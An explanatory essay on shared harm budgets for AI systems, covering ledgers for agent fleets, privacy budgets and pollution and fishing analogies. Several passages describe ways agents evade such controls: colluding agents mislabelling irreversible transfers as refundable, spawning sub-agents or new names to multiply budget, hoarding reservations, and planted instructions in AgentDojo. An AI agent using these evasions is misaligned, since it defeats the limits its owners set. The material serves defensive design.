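# Sharing a limited AI harm budget: who may spend it, and how attackers can use it up

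## What a shared harm budget is and how it runs out

A harm budget is a limit on the total harm, or risk of harm, that many separate decisions may cause over a set period. The budget's operator deducts an amount for each action and stops permitting actions when too little remains. Regulators limit air pollution and fishing in roughly this way, and statisticians use the same method to protect the privacy of people whose records are in a database. In 2026 several researchers proposed harm budgets for AI systems that take many small actions.

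A shared harm budget suits harms that are minor individually but serious in total. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives two examples. In the first, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. The paper rates a single image at severity 2 or 3, and the pattern across millions of them at 4 or 5. In the second, roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but each conversation would fall below the threshold for an incident. California's AI law SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together, whereas European Union rules require financial firms to aggregate IT incidents that share a root cause. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that attention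 to vivid catastrophes leaves out harm that builds up through daily use, though it asks for evidence of such harm rather than assuming it.

Unlike case-by-case rules, a ceiling on total harm means that each permitted action leaves less for everyone else, so someone has to decide who may use the budget. It also lets a hostile user exhaust the budget on purpose so that the operator refuses other people, which is called a depletion attack.

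### Budget, charge and ceiling

Write B for the budget and c₁, c₂, … for the charges, a charge being the amount the operator deducts for one action. The rule is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

A request goes through only if the remaining budget covers the amount it would use. The budget is exhausted when too little remains for the next request, which can happen before it reaches zero. With 0.4 units left, for example, a request that needs 1 unit fails, but one that needs 0.3 succeeds.

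Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) give a program of this kind in only a few lines in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic (Extended Version)*. The program starts with a balance. When a request arrives, it checks whether the balance is at least the amount the request would use. If so, it subtracts that amount and runs the request; otherwise, it returns nothing. When many requests arrive at once, the check and the subtraction have to happen as a single step, or two requests could both pass by counting the same last unit.

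The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in setting the charge. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, designs a budget for fleets of software agents and defines the charge as the loss that remains after all possible refunds, recovery and revocation. Since that loss is uncertain in advance, the charge is deliberately pessimistic. In the experiments, the real loss should exceed it only 5% of the time. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a theoretical proposal for monitoring a single AI system, define risk R as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. They require R ≤ B, but acknowledge that nobody observes R directly, so their system has to infer it from behaviour.

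So the actual harm can be well above or well below B even when the declared charges stay within it. Mohammadi separates the two guarantees. The ledger can ensure that declared charges never exceed the budget, but whether real losses stay under it depends on how accurately the charges reflect the harm.

### Why a check on each action cannot hold the ceiling

A rule that permits any action with a charge of 1 unit or less does not limit total harm. Fifty such actions can add up to 50 units, and 5,000 can add up to 5,000, but every action complies because the rule checks each one without access to the running total. An operator could cap each action at the total budget, B, divided by the number of actions, but only if that number were known and fixed, which it isn't on an open service.

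Many safety limits take this per-unit form. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation standard that failures preventing continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of such failures doubles, but the standard is still met. This is a sensible way to regulate aircraft, but it does not limit the total number of failures. Similarly, Mohammadi's simulated fleet of purchasing agents exceeded its owner's risk limit even though each purchase was within its own cap.

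### Who draws on the same budget

The users of one service may share a harm budget. For example, an AI company might tolerate a certain amount of expected harm from a month of answers on a sensitive subject, and each answer would use up part of it. A budget can also cover one owner's AI agents, and the owner bears the losses whichever agent causes them. The hardest case is a budget shared across several developers, because the public bears the risk and no one tracks the total harm.

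If ten firms each add a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, together they add about 10%. The exact figure is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if the accidents are independent, and lower if one shared flaw would cause them all. The developers concede that they depend on each other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind saying that its framework protects society only if other organisations do something similar. OpenAI assesses "marginal risk", the risk a release adds given what others are already doing. This checks each release separately, so ten additions of 1% could all pass.

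These companies publish thresholds. In the comparison by Anterola and colleagues, a threshold triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability or, in Google DeepMind's rule for cyber attacks, once it adds expected harm "at severe scale". A model that stays below the threshold uses nothing up, and the next model faces the same threshold. The frameworks also contain little about who downstream may obtain a capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, but a shared budget has to address that question.

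Anterola and colleagues describe a method that could be used to calculate charges against a budget. They estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They then subtract the same estimate for a world without AI and add up the differences across attack types. However, they use the result to help set thresholds, and they describe their input values as illustrative. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not appear to set explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and advised against relying mainly on such limits until risk estimates improve. A budget would depend even more on those estimates, because errors in many small charges add up.

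An October 2026 search of research preprints found no AI developer that publicly runs an explicit budget for diffuse social harm. The search did not cover news coverage or the developers' own policy documents, so such a budget may still exist.

### An invented example: 100 units and 200 users

In a hypothetical case, a service has a harm budget of 100 units a month and 200 users who each want one answer. Each answer uses 1 unit, so at most 100 users can get one that month.

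Under first-come rationing, the operator grants requests in order of arrival until the budget runs out. The first 100 users get their answers, and the other 100 get nothing until next month. This is simple and requires no information about the users, but it rewards speed, which may have little to do with need.

The operator could instead give each user an equal share of 0.5 units. This works if half an answer is of some use. But if requests are all-or-nothing, meaning useless unless the operator grants the full charge, no user's share covers a request and the whole budget goes unused. Letting users save their shares does not fully solve this, because after two months everyone holds a full unit, and if all 200 users spend theirs in the same week, that month's total is twice the ceiling.

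A priority rule reserves part of the budget for uses that the operator judges more valuable. Suppose the operator reserves 60 units for hospital staff. It then needs a way to tell hospital staff from other users. If users only have to say that they are hospital staff, others will soon make the same claim. The operator also has to guess how much to reserve. If hospital staff use only 20 units, the other 40 go unused while the operator turns other users away.

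Under first-come rationing, one attacker who sends 100 requests on the first day of the month shuts out all 200 users for the rest of it. This works even if the attacker has no use for the answers. A quota of one request per account would stop this, unless the attacker opens 100 accounts.

### Refuse everyone or exceed the ceiling

Once the budget runs out, the operator must either refuse every request, including harmless and urgent ones, until the budget refills, or grant some and go over the ceiling.

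Refusing requests once the budget runs out keeps recorded harm within the ceiling, but it also causes harm that the ledger leaves out, because the ledger covers only harm from actions, not from their absence. If the service helps doctors check drug doses, a month without it may be worse than the risk it avoids. Exceeding the ceiling keeps the service running, but then the ceiling no longer limits harm. An attacker can exploit either policy by using up the budget, which causes an outage if the operator is known to refuse and lets later requests through if the operator is known to exceed the ceiling.

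Mohammadi proposes a narrower option, in which the budget stays unchanged but a separate authority may approve individual exceptions. These are counted in their own account and recorded for auditors. Their number must also be limited, or the authority could keep approving them indefinitely. Exceptions still exceed the budget, but this is a better way to exceed it because someone has decided to do so and can be asked why. Operators can also tighten admission gradually as the balance falls. This makes the last days before the budget runs out less abrupt, but operators still face the same choice when it does.

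How soon an operator faces that choice depends on how high the charges are. Mohammadi argues that they should err on the high side. Charges that are too high make the operator refuse more requests than it needs to, but it can see and correct that, whereas charges that are too low let real harm through unnoticed.

Overcharging for harmless requests makes the budget easier for an attacker to exhaust. Suppose a typical harmless question has a true expected harm of 0.01 units, but a cautious operator charges 1. A hundred such questions then use up the 100-unit budget after doing about 1 unit of harm. At an accurate charge, the attacker would need 10,000 questions, which would take longer to send and be easier to notice. A filter for dangerous requests doesn't help, because none of these questions are dangerous. In Mohammadi's design, an action the system cannot classify incurs the highest charge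 of any class it might belong to. That is prudent against disguised harmful actions, but it also lets an attacker drain the budget faster by sending actions that are hard to classify. The attacker may not even have to complete an action, because agents in that design reserve budget before they act, and an unused reservation blocks others until it expires.

### Budgets that refill and budgets that do not

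Replenishment restores the budget after a set period. This limits the damage from a depletion attack to one period, though the attacker can attack again in the next. With a monthly reset, a user could spend 100 units on the last day of one month and 100 on the first day of the next, causing 200 units of harm in two days. Mohammadi notes that short periods limit bursts and long ones limit slow campaigns, which is a reason to use both at once.

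Refilling the budget makes sense where the harm fades or where people can tolerate a certain amount per month indefinitely. Some harms, most clearly the loss of privacy, meet neither condition. Privacy is also the field with the most exact theory of a harm budget.

Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one member of it. Suppose an employer reports that 41 of its 500 staff have claimed for psychiatric treatment, and a month later that 40 of 499 have. Nobody can learn about an individual from either report alone, but anyone who knows which colleague left can compare the two and work out that this colleague had made a claim. Differential privacy adds a little random noise to each published result, so the employer might report 43 and then 38, and the difference would not prove that the colleague who left had made a claim.

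The Greek letter ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the protection. Take two databases that differ only in one person's record. An analysis is ε-differentially private if, for every result it might produce,

probability of the result with one database ≤ e^ε × probability of the result with the other,

where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.72. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 0 the records would have no influence on the results, which would then be worthless as statistics. Haselwarter and colleagues also give a looser version with a second parameter, δ, for a small probability that the limit fails.

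Suppose an observer who has seen a study that left out a woman's record would think it 10% likely that she has some illness. If the study includes her record and uses ε = 0.5, the result can raise that estimate to about 15.5% at most. A second study with the same ε can raise it to about 23% at most. Each study can multiply the odds by up to e^0.5, so two can multiply them by up to e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1. Because the exponents add, releases with parameters ε₁, ε₂, … are together no worse for privacy than a single release with parameter ε₁ + ε₂ + … . The custodian of the data can therefore fix a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and deduct each release from it. A total of ε = 1 allows two releases at 0.5 or ten at 0.1.

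This is a harm budget in the strict sense, and its charges are better justified than most. Each is a proven limit, provided the software adds the noise correctly and reports the right charge. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use the method, according to the American standards agency NIST, which has published guidelines to help organisations judge vendors' promises. However, ε limits how much others can infer about a person, not how much that inference harms them.

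The privacy budget for a fixed set of records does not refill, since nobody can make readers forget what a release revealed. Once it runs out, later analysts get nothing from that dataset, so a depletion attack has to succeed only once. Haselwarter and colleagues describe storing each noisy answer and returning the same one whenever the question recurs, which uses none of the budget because it reveals nothing new. An attacker can then no longer use up the budget by repeating one question, but can still do so by asking many different ones.

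## A fleet of AI agents spending one risk limit

The irreversibility budget is a shared ledger for AI agents that spend money, delete data or take other actions that nobody can fully undo. Mohammadi designed it with Laurent Bindschaedler at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. It is a harm budget in the strict sense, but unlike a privacy budget, it refills (after each trading day in the main example). They tested it only in a simulation with invented purchases and losses.

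The term comes from an earlier proposal for military AI agents, *The Controllability Trap* (2026). Each action gets a score from 0, for a fully reversible action, to 1, for an action such as transmitting a weapons release authorisation. Once an agent's running total reaches a limit the commander sets, it must stop and ask a human for fresh authority. Mohammadi argues that adding up scores suits a few closely supervised agents. In a dense fleet, agents can split or mislabel their actions, and one event can worsen many losses at once.

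### Pricing and reserving an order

The simulated company runs 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. An agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and a second rule limits how often. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable losses per trading day. It usually gets some of its money back on an order, 75% on average.

Mohammadi sets the charge at the 95th percentile of the loss. In the simulation this is $0.52 for each dollar spent, about twice the average loss of $0.25. A typical $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the $250,000 budget, and orders worth about $480,000 use all of it. The company can expect to lose a quarter of the value of those orders, or $120,000, which is 48% of the loss it tolerates. Losses in the simulation settled at about the same level.

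So the budget runs out when the company has used only about half of its real tolerance. Each order is charged as if it will go badly, but with 30 or so independent orders, it is very unlikely that nearly all will.

A percentile charge can also be too low. If an action has a 4% chance of causing a $100 loss and otherwise causes none, the 95th percentile of its loss is zero. An agent could repeat it without using any budget, although 100 such actions would lose $400 on average. In finance, this measure is called value-at-risk, and Mohammadi acknowledges that its value for combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate values. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, avoids that problem and would give a charge of $80 here. The choice of measure matters little for purchase orders, since nearly all of them lose something. It would matter much more for an AI system whose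 actions are almost always harmless but occasionally disastrous.

Every order draws on three nested ledgers, one for the agent, one for its workflow and one for the company. When an agent proposes an order, software that the agent cannot alter works out the charge and checks all three ledgers in a single step. If the charge would push the total reserved and committed in any ledger over budget, the software rejects the order. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three. It confirms the reservation when the order goes through and cancels it if the agent abandons the order or recovers the money.

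For example, an order with a $7,800 charge might arrive when the agent has $10,000 left, its workflow $5,000 and the company $90,000. The software would refuse the order because the charge exceeds what the workflow has left. In a test on one machine, reserving and confirming took 2.6 microseconds, but that was without saving anything to disk or coordinating with other machines.

### Per-order checks against a shared ledger

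On a normal day, routine orders use about 85% of the budget. The simulation adds a price alert that makes all the agents more likely to buy at the same time. For 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps, the alert raises each agent's chance of proposing an order from 0.05% to 5% per step. That gives about 125 proposals during those 50 steps and about 24 in the rest of the day.

Mohammadi ran the fleet with checks only on the size of each order and how often each agent ordered. Every order passed, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, with losses averaging 2.4 times the limit. With the shared ledger, it stayed within the limit in all 300 runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.3% under the simulated conditions.

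Without the ledger, a fleet of ten agents stayed within the $250,000 limit, but losses reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Losses grew in proportion to fleet size, from 2.4 times the limit with 50 agents to twenty times that with 1,000, while the limit stayed fixed. A real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate larger losses.

A circuit breaker, which stops all buying once observed losses reach the limit, came closer. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when loss data arrived instantly, and at 2.2 times when it arrived 50 steps late. By the time a loss shows up, the company can no longer take back the order that caused it.

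### Dividing the budget

The basic ledger rations the budget first come, first served, so a burst can take whatever the routine orders have left. In the simulation, 14% of the burst's orders went through, after which even ordinary orders failed until the budget refilled. A larger budget would leave more for later orders, but when Mohammadi set it at twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. This is because, by the earlier arithmetic, using all of a $500,000 budget would cause average losses of about 96% of the tolerance, so losses on a slightly unlucky day would exceed it.

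An attacker can also use up the budget. In one test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into many small orders. The per-order checks let all of it through, and losses reached 3.9 times the limit. The ledger let through only $459,000, no matter how small the orders were, because the charge depends on the amount spent. But the charges on $459,000 of orders come to about $239,000, or 95% of the day's budget, so the company's honest agents can buy almost nothing even though its losses stay within the limit.

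Mohammadi then capped each principal, meaning anyone or anything with its own ledger, at 5% of the budget. This reduced the attackers' total to $200,000. The cap would also restrict honest agents, since 5% of the budget covers orders up to about $24,000 and the company's rules allow orders up to $50,000.

The paper also reports that the "bound holds against 40 colluders" but does not specify which bound. It probably means that the company's total stayed within its limit, not that the colluders' share was limited, because twenty principals at 5% each can fill the whole budget. The ledger would keep the total within the limit against any number of colluders, even without the cap. The result does not show whether the other ten agents in a fleet of 50 could still use any of the budget.

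A 2% cap would give each of the 50 agents a share that the others could not take. But 2% is $5,000 in charges, and the median order needs $7,800, so more than half of all orders would fail even on a day with no attack. Because purchase orders are all-or-nothing, equal shares work badly for them unless agents can pool their shares or the owner redistributes what small users leave unspent, as under max-min fairness.

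Setting limits for whole workflows avoids much of this problem, because a single order is small compared with a workflow's share. With one ledger for the whole company, a rogue workflow cut an innocent workflow's throughput to 48% of its usual level. A nested ledger with a sub-budget of 60% of the total raised that to 89%. This protection works only if the attacker can't join other workflows or create new ones.

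An attacker can also wait for the budget to refill. Mohammadi simulated a campaign spread over three periods, and 72% of it got through because the ledger reset each time. Mohammadi also tested a second ceiling across all three periods, set at 1.5 times the budget for one period, and describes the result as either an outage or no help. Routine orders alone would use about 2.55 budgets over three periods, so they would reach that ceiling during the second period. A ceiling high enough to let them all through would block very little, since the per-period limits already cap the total at three budgets. Combining short and long limits is therefore harder when routine orders already use most of the budget.

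The owner can also have an authority approve exceptions after the budget runs out. With up to 50 approvals per period, activity after the burst recovered to 93%, but this added $75,000 of exposure, or 30% of the company's tolerance. Mohammadi leaves approved exceptions out when counting the runs that exceeded the limit, so a ledger could have a perfect record on that measure while total losses were above $250,000.

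### Reservations that nobody completes

Mohammadi suggests letting old reservations expire to counter attackers who hoard them to block other agents, and argues that fair shares also help. These defences against hoarding are largely untested. The test of the 5% cap measured how much the attackers bought, but not how many honest orders their unfinished reservations would have blocked, and the simulation did not run the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling.

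Letting reservations expire can also break the ceiling. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example with a budget of two payments, one each for agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software treats A as failed and returns its unit to the shared budget. B spends that unit, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two. Waiting longer before returning the unit would not solve this, because a missing reply looks the same whether the payment failed or is only late.

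Zhu and Wang therefore keep the charge in place until the payment service confirms the payment or proves that it did not happen and cannot happen later. If neither occurs, the system can retire the unit permanently. This protects the ceiling, but it lets a hoarder tie up the budget for good by starting actions with no clear outcome.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running AI agents, releases a reservation if the action certainly never started, but normally counts the maximum against the budget if the action may have started and its outcome is unclear. An operator could follow the same rule and let reservations expire only for orders that no agent has sent. For orders already sent, the operator would need to cap how many each agent can have unresolved at a time.

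Similarly, if two machines keep separate copies of the ledger and lose contact when one unit is left, both can spend that unit. Zhu and Wang prevent this by giving each machine exclusive units in advance, but those units go unused if the machine is idle.

### When the charges are wrong

Mohammadi also tested how much wrong charges matter. When the charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When the charges were four times too high, the fleet completed only 5% of the value it had proposed.

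Colluding agents could also label final transfers as refundable, because a refundable transfer uses less of the budget. In the simulation, this let them move $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. Mohammadi's design tries to prevent this by having a registry assign the label based on the tool the agent uses, the service the tool contacts and the receipt that comes back. The company then has to trust the people who write and audit the registry.

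Charging orders by type is still worthwhile when the labels are right. The fleet completed 1.8 times as much business as under a cap that counted every order in full. This fell to 1.2 times as much when the types of order were more alike.

The ledger can fail to limit correlated losses even when every agent is honest. Mohammadi simulated a burst that also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25% and so raised the average loss to $0.75 per dollar, above the $0.52 charge. If all $480,000 of orders came from such a burst, the company would lose $360,000 on average. In the simulation, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger showed no problem.

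Raising the charges during a burst works only if the operator detects the burst almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the burst. This is probably because the budget runs out after about seven steps. Agents propose about 2.5 orders per step during a burst, and the ledger admits only 17 or 18 burst orders in total.

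Records of AI agents suggest that they tend to act alike. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 agent runs from two public benchmarks. One, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in material that agents read while doing other work. On average, a planted instruction led to the same external action in 84% of runs, although the agents were working on different tasks. This supports the idea of a shared burst, but it does not show that losses also become harder to recover during a burst, which caused the 59% failure rate.

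*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calls setting a fleet's total risk limit as if its agents were independent the "decisive governance error". It recommends keeping a register of the models, prompts, tools and credentials that agents share, because two agents on different models are safer together than two on the same model. An owner could use such a register to deduct more from the limit for agents that share a model, but how much more is still an open question.

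### Sub-agents and new names

Many agents can create sub-agents to do parts of a task. If each new agent received its own 5 units of the budget, an agent with 5 units could create ten sub-agents and control 55 units in total. The sub-agents would be Sybil identities, like web domains that one company registers to get around a browser's limits, and a cap on each agent would not prevent an agent from gaining budget this way.

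One remedy, used in Zhang's system, is to count every action against the budgets of the agent that takes it and all the agents above it. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, a sub-agent's limit comes out of its parent's remaining budget, and each payment counts against both. *L3M* (2026) treats the budget as a loan. The software blocks any loan to a sub-agent that exceeds what its parent has left, and the loan returns to the parent when the sub-agent retires. Under any of these rules, an agent with 5 units can create any number of sub-agents, but together they still have only 5 units.

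*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a weaker rule, in which each sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, with separate ceilings for irreversible actions and other risks. This prevents the remaining budget from growing along any single chain of delegation, but sub-agents of the same parent can still exceed the limit together. If a parent has used 6 of its 10 units and creates two sub-agents, each could use 4 more, bringing the total to 14 unless their use also counted against a shared account.

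A fleet can also overcount its budget when separate lines of work merge. If two agents pass the same unit to a shared sub-agent, adding up what it received would count that unit twice. Zhu and Wang allow budgets to merge only after checking that they share no units.

Agents can exceed their shares of the budget even when it is divided correctly. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than their parent's, and reports no violations of that rule in 50 trials. But in one trial, an agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) before the software stopped it. Zhu and Wang point out that this system checks between actions, so one large request can exceed the budget before its size is known.

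Token budgets limit computing costs and only resemble harm budgets, but they provide evidence from working systems. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed overruns from public reports about 21 agent frameworks, though the sample cannot show how common overruns are. In eleven of these incidents, several sub-agents drew on one budget at the same time. When Khan reproduced this problem without locking the shared balance, the agents exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, but they never did so with a locked counter. Khan's default method also reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost, so caution about charges ties up budget here too.

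Counting a sub-agent's use of the budget against the agents above it works only if the operator can identify those agents. An agent that supplies its own name can pick a new one and start again with a full budget. AI Engineer (2026), reporting a conference talk by Sachin Malhotra of Anthropic, recommends having a trusted proxy attach the identity. Microsoft recommends giving each run of an agent a single identifier, so that all its calls count against the same budget, including those that sub-agents make through different services or accounts.

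Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, assign the budget to subtasks. Before a task begins, the operator's software sets a fixed plan of subtasks, each of which can receive only one ordinary grant of tokens. Retrying a subtask, restarting it or renaming the agent does not provide another grant. Interrupted subtasks can draw on a shared recovery pool, which does not refill during the task.

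The researchers tested this defence in simulated customer-service work against attacks that make agents waste tokens. Token use fell most against oversized tool outputs, by 77%, from about 913,000 to 211,000. Against repeated false error messages, it fell by only 5% at the highest intensity. In the heaviest version of an attack that fills the agent's working text with useless material, token use fell by 22.5%, but agents completed 43% of tasks, compared with 57% without the defence. Across the three types of attack, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21% to 31% without it.

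An attacker can still use up a subtask's grant and the recovery pool, which makes that task fail. The method also requires the operator to know the subtasks in advance, so it suits routine work better than open-ended research. Each new task comes with new grants, so a user who can start many tasks, from one account or several, can still multiply their budget.

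## First come, first served: air pollution permits and fishing quotas

Mohammadi's purchasing agents draw on their ledger first come, first served, and it refills every trading day, so an agent that misses out can try again the next morning. Governments have rationed two public limits in much the same way for decades. The first limits new air pollution in parts of the United States where the air is still clean. It is a harm budget in the strict sense, with added pollution as the measure of harm, and it does not refill on any schedule. The second limits the total catch in a fishery and typically resets each season. It only resembles a harm budget, because the fish it counts are also what the fishers want, but fisheries provide better evidence of how people behave under first-come rationing.

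### How a factory uses up clean air

In 1977 Congress added the Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme to the Clean Air Act. It covers areas where the air is cleaner than national standards require. For several pollutants it sets an "increment", the most that the concentration may rise above a baseline level. Under the federal regulation, *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (eCFR), most areas start in Class II, where the annual average may rise by 4 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles (PM2.5) and by 20 for sulphur dioxide. In large national parks and wilderness areas the limits are 1 and 2. The air must also stay within the national standard, even if some of the increment is left.

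The baseline is the pollutant concentration on the date when the first large new plant in the area submits a complete permit application. Pollution from a small workshop counts as part of the baseline if the workshop opened before that date, but uses up some of the increment if an identical workshop opened a month later. The law professor Stensvaag (2005) calls the way these dates arise random and chaotic. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to replace them with a single national date, but a federal appeals court rejected this in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979). The court found that Congress had known about the unequal treatment and accepted it because states could then require the first applicant to measure existing air quality.

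A permit limits a plant's emissions in tons per year, but the increment is measured as a concentration, so the applicant has to model how the pollution will spread. *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2006) gives an example in which one plant's 15 tons a year raise the concentration by 2 micrograms, another's 60 tons raise it by 7, and 25 tons from small scattered sources raise it by 3. Together they use 12 micrograms of the increment. A plant's pollution also spreads unevenly, so it uses more of the increment in some places than in others, and the increment is in effect tracked separately at each location.

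These charges are estimates, and regulators rarely check them against measurements of the air. The appeals court held that EPA could not drop the requirement for applicants to measure the air before building, because measurements would help show whether the models were right. EPA continued to argue that the measurements were often unnecessary. Stensvaag found that regulators rarely record a measured baseline and instead add up the modelled charges. The regulation also lets states leave some pollution out of the count, including particles from construction and pollution from new sources abroad. So pollution can rise by more than the increment while the recorded total stays within it.

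### Three plants and 4 micrograms

Suppose three plants want to build near the same town, in a Class II area where no large plant has applied before. The annual increment for fine particles is 4 micrograms. Modeling shows that the first plant would add 2.2 at the worst-affected point. Nobody has used any of the increment yet, so the plant only has to show that its own pollution fits.

The second plant would add 1.2 at the same point. Its owner has to work out how much of the increment the first plant has used, and then show that 1.2 fits into the remaining 1.8. That leaves 0.6 for the third plant, which would add 0.9. The third plant therefore cannot get a permit for its current design, even if it would employ more people than the other two or produce more per ton of pollution.

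The third plant is now 0.3 micrograms short. Stensvaag says it can install better pollution controls, build somewhere else, or persuade an existing plant to cut its emissions. The first two plants, which never had to bargain for their shares, can now charge the third for part of them.

The state can also make room by ordering existing plants to pollute less. Or it can permit more pollution by moving the area into Class III, where the increment for fine particles is 8 micrograms. That move requires the governor's approval and the agreement of local governments representing most of the area's residents.

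If the total has already gone over the increment, the state must revise its clean-air plan within 60 days, or by a later date that EPA sets. The appeals court said that EPA could, where appropriate, require existing plants to reduce their operations or install new controls, so an early permit is not completely safe. Otherwise, the increment becomes available again only when someone pollutes less, and a plant can hold its share for as long as it runs, which may be 40 years.

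### Who decides who gets the increment

The Clean Air Act limits the total but, as Stensvaag points out, does not specify how to divide it among competing applicants. In *Prevention of Significant Air Quality Deterioration* (1978), EPA said it would generally allocate increments "first-come, first-served" until states took over the programme. It doubted this would be adequate in the long term and suggested alternatives. Plants could sell part of their permits if they cut emissions, pay a fee for each unit of pollution, or buy pollution rights attached to land.

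EPA also added two modest safeguards. It would notify the state's governor if one plant was likely to use up the rest of the increment. If two states disagreed, plants in either state could use no more than half of the increment at the border.

Environmental groups asked the appeals court to order EPA to keep part of every increment in reserve. The court refused, ruling that EPA could enforce the ceiling but could not tell states how to manage growth beneath it.

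States have broad powers to reject a plant or limit its size to leave room for later ones. They can also exempt non-profit hospitals and schools from the permit review, which is a simple priority rule.

New York went further and adopted a quota. Under a policy that Stensvaag quotes from a 1983 decision, a project needed clearance from the director's office to use more than a quarter of the available annual increment or more than three-quarters of the available short-term increment. In the example above, the first plant could use only 1 microgram without clearance, instead of 2.2.

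The effect on later plants depends on what "available" means. If it means the full increment, four plants can use up all 4 micrograms. If it means whatever is left, the first plant can have 1 microgram, the second 0.75 and the third 0.56. The increment then never quite runs out, but the shares eventually become too small for a plant to use. A regulator could also protect later plants by releasing the increment gradually, as some systems do with privacy budgets.

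Few states seem to have used these powers. Stensvaag found in 2006 that first-come rationing persisted almost everywhere, and that regulators had often granted nearly the whole increment to the first applicant. In 1981 EPA approved a looser emission limit predicted to use 87.3 of the 91 micrograms in the daily increment for sulphur dioxide. One likely reason for not keeping a reserve is that the first applicant offers a specific factory with specific jobs, whereas the companies that would benefit from a reserve may not exist yet.

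### Permits that plants do not fully use

First-come rationing also encourages applicants to ask for more than they need, because they may not be able to get more later. EPA partly remedies this by counting what an existing plant actually emits instead of what its permit allows.

In an EPA example that Stensvaag discusses, plant A has a permit for 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year but emits only 300 because demand for its product is weak. When plant B applies, regulators can count A at 300 tons. Stensvaag supposes that A uses 8 micrograms of the increment at 300 tons and 16 at 600. If the annual increment is 20 micrograms, counting A at 300 tons leaves 12 for B instead of 4.

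However, A keeps its permit for 600 tons. If demand recovers and A emits the full 600 tons, the two plants together use 28 micrograms, 8 more than the increment, without either violating its permit. The fleet of purchasing agents had the same problem with expired reservations. EPA could have prevented the excess by reducing A's permit to 300 tons, but Stensvaag found nothing in the agency's writings to suggest that it would.

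The remedy also does not apply to a plant that has yet to begin normal operations. The regulation counts such a plant at its full potential emissions, so a company can reserve part of the increment before the plant has produced anything. This is sensible if the company opens the plant, but it blocks other applicants needlessly if the company abandons the project.

Small sources can use up the increment without applying for any of it. Once the first large plant has set the baseline date, new emissions from cars, small factories and home wood stoves all count against the increment. Alaska's permit programme for small sources did not require them to stay within it, and EPA accepted that the state might permit a source that exceeded it. The state would then have to correct the problem through its clean-air plan.

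Even some large plants avoid the full calculation. Under a draft EPA manual from 1990, a plant that would add no more than 1 microgram to the annual average did not have to add up what others had used. Twenty-one plants that each added 0.99 micrograms of sulphur dioxide at the same point would therefore avoid the calculation but together exceed the 20-microgram increment. The next plant above the threshold would have to count them all, and the increment would already be used up.

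### Why fishing boats race

Building a factory takes years, which limits how fast anyone can use up an air pollution increment, but fishing boats can use up a catch limit in days.

Suppose regulators allow a catch of 1,000 tonnes and close the fishery when the fleet reaches it. Fifty boats each catch 1 tonne a day, so the season lasts 20 days and each boat lands 20 tonnes. One owner then buys a bigger boat that catches 2 tonnes a day. The season now lasts 19.6 days, and the bigger boat lands about 39 tonnes while each of the others lands 19.6.

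The other owners have the same incentive to buy bigger boats. Once they all have, the season lasts 10 days and each boat still lands 20 tonnes, but the owners have paid for 50 bigger boats. None of them can gain by going back to a small boat, because a single small boat among 49 big ones would land only about 10 tonnes.

Economists call this the race to fish. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, explains that owners spend more than they should on boats in order to beat one another. The short seasons that result also damage the environment and make the work more dangerous. The waste comes from letting boats compete for shares of the catch, and it can occur even when the fleet keeps to the ceiling, as in the example, where it never lands more than 1,000 tonnes.

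### What individual catch shares changed

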